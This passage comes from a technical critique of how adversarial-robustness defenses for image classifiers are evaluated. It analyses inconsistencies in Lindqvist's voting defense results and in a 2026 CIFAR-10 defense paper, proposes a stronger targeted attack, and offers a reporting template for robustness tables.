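Accuracy under PGD never rises as the budget grows, so the tables pass the first half of the first check. They stop at 16/255, which is too small a budget to show whether accuracy eventually collapses, as it must. The vote's accuracy falls by only about 5 points between 4/255 and 16/255, even though its network was not trained on attacked images.

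The Auto-PGD row with the DLR loss at L2 3.0 looks wrong even for the undefended network. This targeted attack leaves that network with 37.90% accuracy, while ordinary PGD leaves it with 0.03%. An attack that fails so often on an undefended network can't be used to judge a defended one, so the 79.20% and 78.00% in the same row mean very little. The same attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0.00% at L-infinity 4/255, so the problem is probably its L2 settings.

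The 79.20% also appears to fail the fourth check because, as Lindqvist notes, it exceeds the clean accuracy of 77.15%. But the 79.20% was measured on 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. Comparing it with the clean accuracy on the same 1,000 images would settle the question.

Chance cannot explain the Square result. Square leaves the vote about 48% accurate at a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, while PGD leaves it about 65% accurate at the larger budget of 16/255. True accuracy under attack can't rise as the budget grows, so the 65% is too high by well over ten points.

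The tailored attack, which tries to raise the summed loss of the four versions, fails the third check by a similar amount. At 16/255 it reduces accuracy only to 75.55%, less than 3 points below clean accuracy, while standard PGD reduces it to about 65%. The attacker could have used the PGD images instead and lowered accuracy by about ten more points.

PGD may lower accuracy even further than 65%, because an attacker can try all four starting points and submit whichever image works. Each starting point alone lowers accuracy at 16/255 by about 13 points. Combined accuracy would be about 26% if the four attacks succeed on entirely different images, and 65% if they succeed on the same ones. Lindqvist reports the four results separately, so the combined figure could be anywhere in between.

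The early version of the paper gives lower figures for the vote, at most about 53% at 16/255 under PGD. Changes in the network or the test therefore account for part of the later 65%, and a reader of only one version would not know how sensitive the result is to them.

### What the main attacks were aimed at

The poster's results for each version at L-infinity 4/255 suggest that PGD attacked one version of the image and ignored the vote. The network inside the defense was 76.19% accurate on unaltered images. After the attack, the accuracies were:

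| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As attacked | 0.00% |
| Mirrored | 72.74% |
| Negative | 33.09% |
| Mirrored negative | 72.40% |
| Vote | 70.59% |

The attack succeeded completely against one version but barely affected the two mirrored ones, which then outvoted the first. An attack aimed at the vote would have done less damage to the first version in order to do more to the others.

By the definitions used here, this is close to a zero-knowledge test of the vote. The attacker has the network and computes images that fool it on one input, as an attacker unaware of the vote would. Choosing among four starting points adds little, because the network was trained on all four kinds of image and the results differ by less than 0.2 points.

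Lindqvist correctly notes that a perfect-knowledge attacker must also get at least two of the other versions misclassified, but running PGD on a single version doesn't optimize for this. The same problem affects Lindqvist's claim to beat adversarial training by up to about 50 points, because the attack targeted the whole adversarially trained network but only one of the four versions in the vote.

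### Do conflicting outputs misdirect the attack?

The summed loss fails even though it takes all four versions into account. Lindqvist's explanation is that conflicting outputs from the versions misdirect an adaptive attack.

This may explain why the search failed, but it is little evidence of robustness, because images that fool the vote may still exist. At 16/255, standard PGD had already found such images, and the summed attack missed many of them.

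The poster also gives some evidence against a strong conflict. PGD attacked only the first version, yet accuracy on the negative fell from roughly 76% to 33%. A change that fools the network on an image often fools it on the negative too, so an attacker can make progress on both at once. The two mirrored versions also lost a few points, which a strong conflict should have prevented. These figures are for a budget of 4/255, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of where the gradients point.

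The attack would still work if the gradients merely differed. Suppose the gradients for the four versions, each converted back to the original orientation, have the same length G and are at right angles to each other. Their sum has length 2G, and a small L2 step along it raises each version's loss half as fast as a step aimed at that version alone. If the network were roughly linear, a joint attack with an L2 budget of 3.0 would damage each version about as much as a single attack with a budget of 1.5. With a budget of 1.5, PGD reduces an undefended network's accuracy to between 0.19% and 4.32%. The gradients would cancel only if they pointed in opposite directions, and an evaluator can measure the angles directly.

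The summed loss has a more ordinary weakness. If each term is a cross-entropy loss, the total can keep rising while the attack makes one wrong vote ever more certain. Compare two perturbations:

| | Probability of the correct label on the four versions | Summed loss | Wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 9.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.4 | 4, if another label scores above 0.2 each time |

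The attack selects A, which leaves the vote correct. Tramèr and colleagues would call this loss inconsistent. An untargeted sum also does not push the wrong votes toward the same class, which matters when only two versions are misclassified.

### An experiment that would decide

These signs make the test inconclusive, but nobody has broken the defense by producing images that fool the vote on most of ImageNet at 4/255. There appears to have been no independent attack on it since Lindqvist published the paper at the security conference ISC in 2023. The lack of attacks is weak evidence of strength, because Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was only one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten that proposed them.

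A better attack would pick one wrong label t for all four versions and stop rewarding a version once it is safely fooled. Write T₁ to T₄ for the four transformations and Z for the network's logits. The attack maximises

Σₖ min(Z(Tₖx′)ₜ − max over i ≠ t of Z(Tₖx′)ᵢ, κ)

Each term is the lead of label t on one version, capped at a small positive margin κ. The sum reaches its maximum, 4κ, only when all four versions are labeled t, in which case the vote returns t under any tie rule. Mirroring and inverting both have exact gradients, so the attack needs no approximation.

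The evaluator would run the tailored attack at L-infinity 4/255 and L2 3.0 on 1,000 images, trying the nine highest-scoring wrong labels for each. With 200 steps per label, each budget takes 7.2 million gradients, so both take four hours at 1,000 gradients a second. Some runs should start from the saved PGD and Square images that fit the budget, so that the tailored attack can't do worse than either. The evaluator then scores every saved image on the unmodified vote, with a stated rule for ties, and repeats the attack at L-infinity 0.5 to check that accuracy falls to 0.1% or less.

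MadryLab's adversarially trained networks keep about 33% accuracy at 4/255. If the vote's accuracy falls below that, it loses its claimed advantage. If its accuracy stays near 66% after the evaluator doubles the number of attack steps, and the check at 0.5 succeeds, the vote would be a far more interesting defense than the present tables can establish. Given the record of defenses without adversarial training, a fall below 33% is more likely.

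### A paper that reports more

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, give a reader much more to check. Their CIFAR-10 classifier contains units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They report 76.63% accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for random defenses, averaging gradients over 20 draws. They also state the settings for PGD, with five random starts and five draws per step:

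| PGD steps | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.80% | 82.32% |
| 20 | 77.90% | 82.28% |
| 50 | 76.51% | 82.26% |
| 100 | 76.10% | 82.11% |

Accuracy falls with more steps, as expected, and the last doubling still lowers the L-infinity result by 0.4 points. Accuracy under Square is 81.81%, which is higher than under the attacks that use gradients, also as expected.

One result fails the third check. PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduce the classifier's accuracy to 70.59% at 8/255, six points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, so an attacker who had never seen the defense did better than one with all its weights. Habibi and colleagues note this and warn that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

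The abstract still reports 76.63% and claims a lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure's 71.29%. That lead disappears if the lowest accuracy the paper reports for its own defense is used instead. The comparison was also weak because later attacks with better gradients had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to far below 71%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing a new defense with the lowest accuracy anyone has found for an earlier one.

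The ± 0.76 points that Habibi and colleagues attach to their main result is the variation between five separately trained networks, not the sampling error described above. A table should state which of the two it gives. Their text is also inconsistent about the number of pretraining rounds, giving 700 in one passage and 400 in others, but the training command they print uses 400.

### A reporting template

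As Carlini and colleagues advise, a table with a few different, well-tuned attacks is more useful than a long one with many similar attacks. They also warn against following any checklist blindly, because a useless defense could satisfy every item. The template below extends the earlier table row for Filter A, an invented defense that cleans CIFAR-10 images before a network classifies them.

| Item | Example entry |
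|---|---|
| Defense tested | Filter A and its network, the same version in every row |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the filter, its code and all trained weights |
| Norm and budget | L-infinity, 8/255, on 0–1 images before normalisation |
| Images | 1,000 random test images, 32 by 32 pixels, same set for every attack |
| Clean accuracy | 88.0% on these 1,000 images |
| What the attack optimises | Loss of the filter and network together, with exact gradients |
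| Attack settings | Untargeted PGD, 100 steps of 2/255, 10 random starts |
| Convergence | 200 steps lower accuracy by a further 0.1 points |
| Randomness | None; otherwise the draws per step and the scoring rule |
| Ties and rejected images | The filter never rejects an image; there is no vote |
| Counting rule | Images misread before the attack count as errors |
| Main result | 51.0% ± 3.1 points, the worst case per image over all attacks |
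| Unaware attacker | 79.0% at the same norm and budget, on the same images |
| Second norm | L2 0.5: 64.0%; correct under both norms: 49.5% |
| Very large budget | 0% at L-infinity 255/255 |
| Files | Code, trained weights and all attacked images |

The counting rule needs its own line because it can differ even between papers by the same author. In the XGBoost paper, Lindqvist counts only the samples that the classifier got right before the attack.

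The files save other researchers the most time. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated the defenses from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. If the attacked images are also published, anyone can measure the perturbations and rerun the classifier to confirm every success in the table without repeating the attack.
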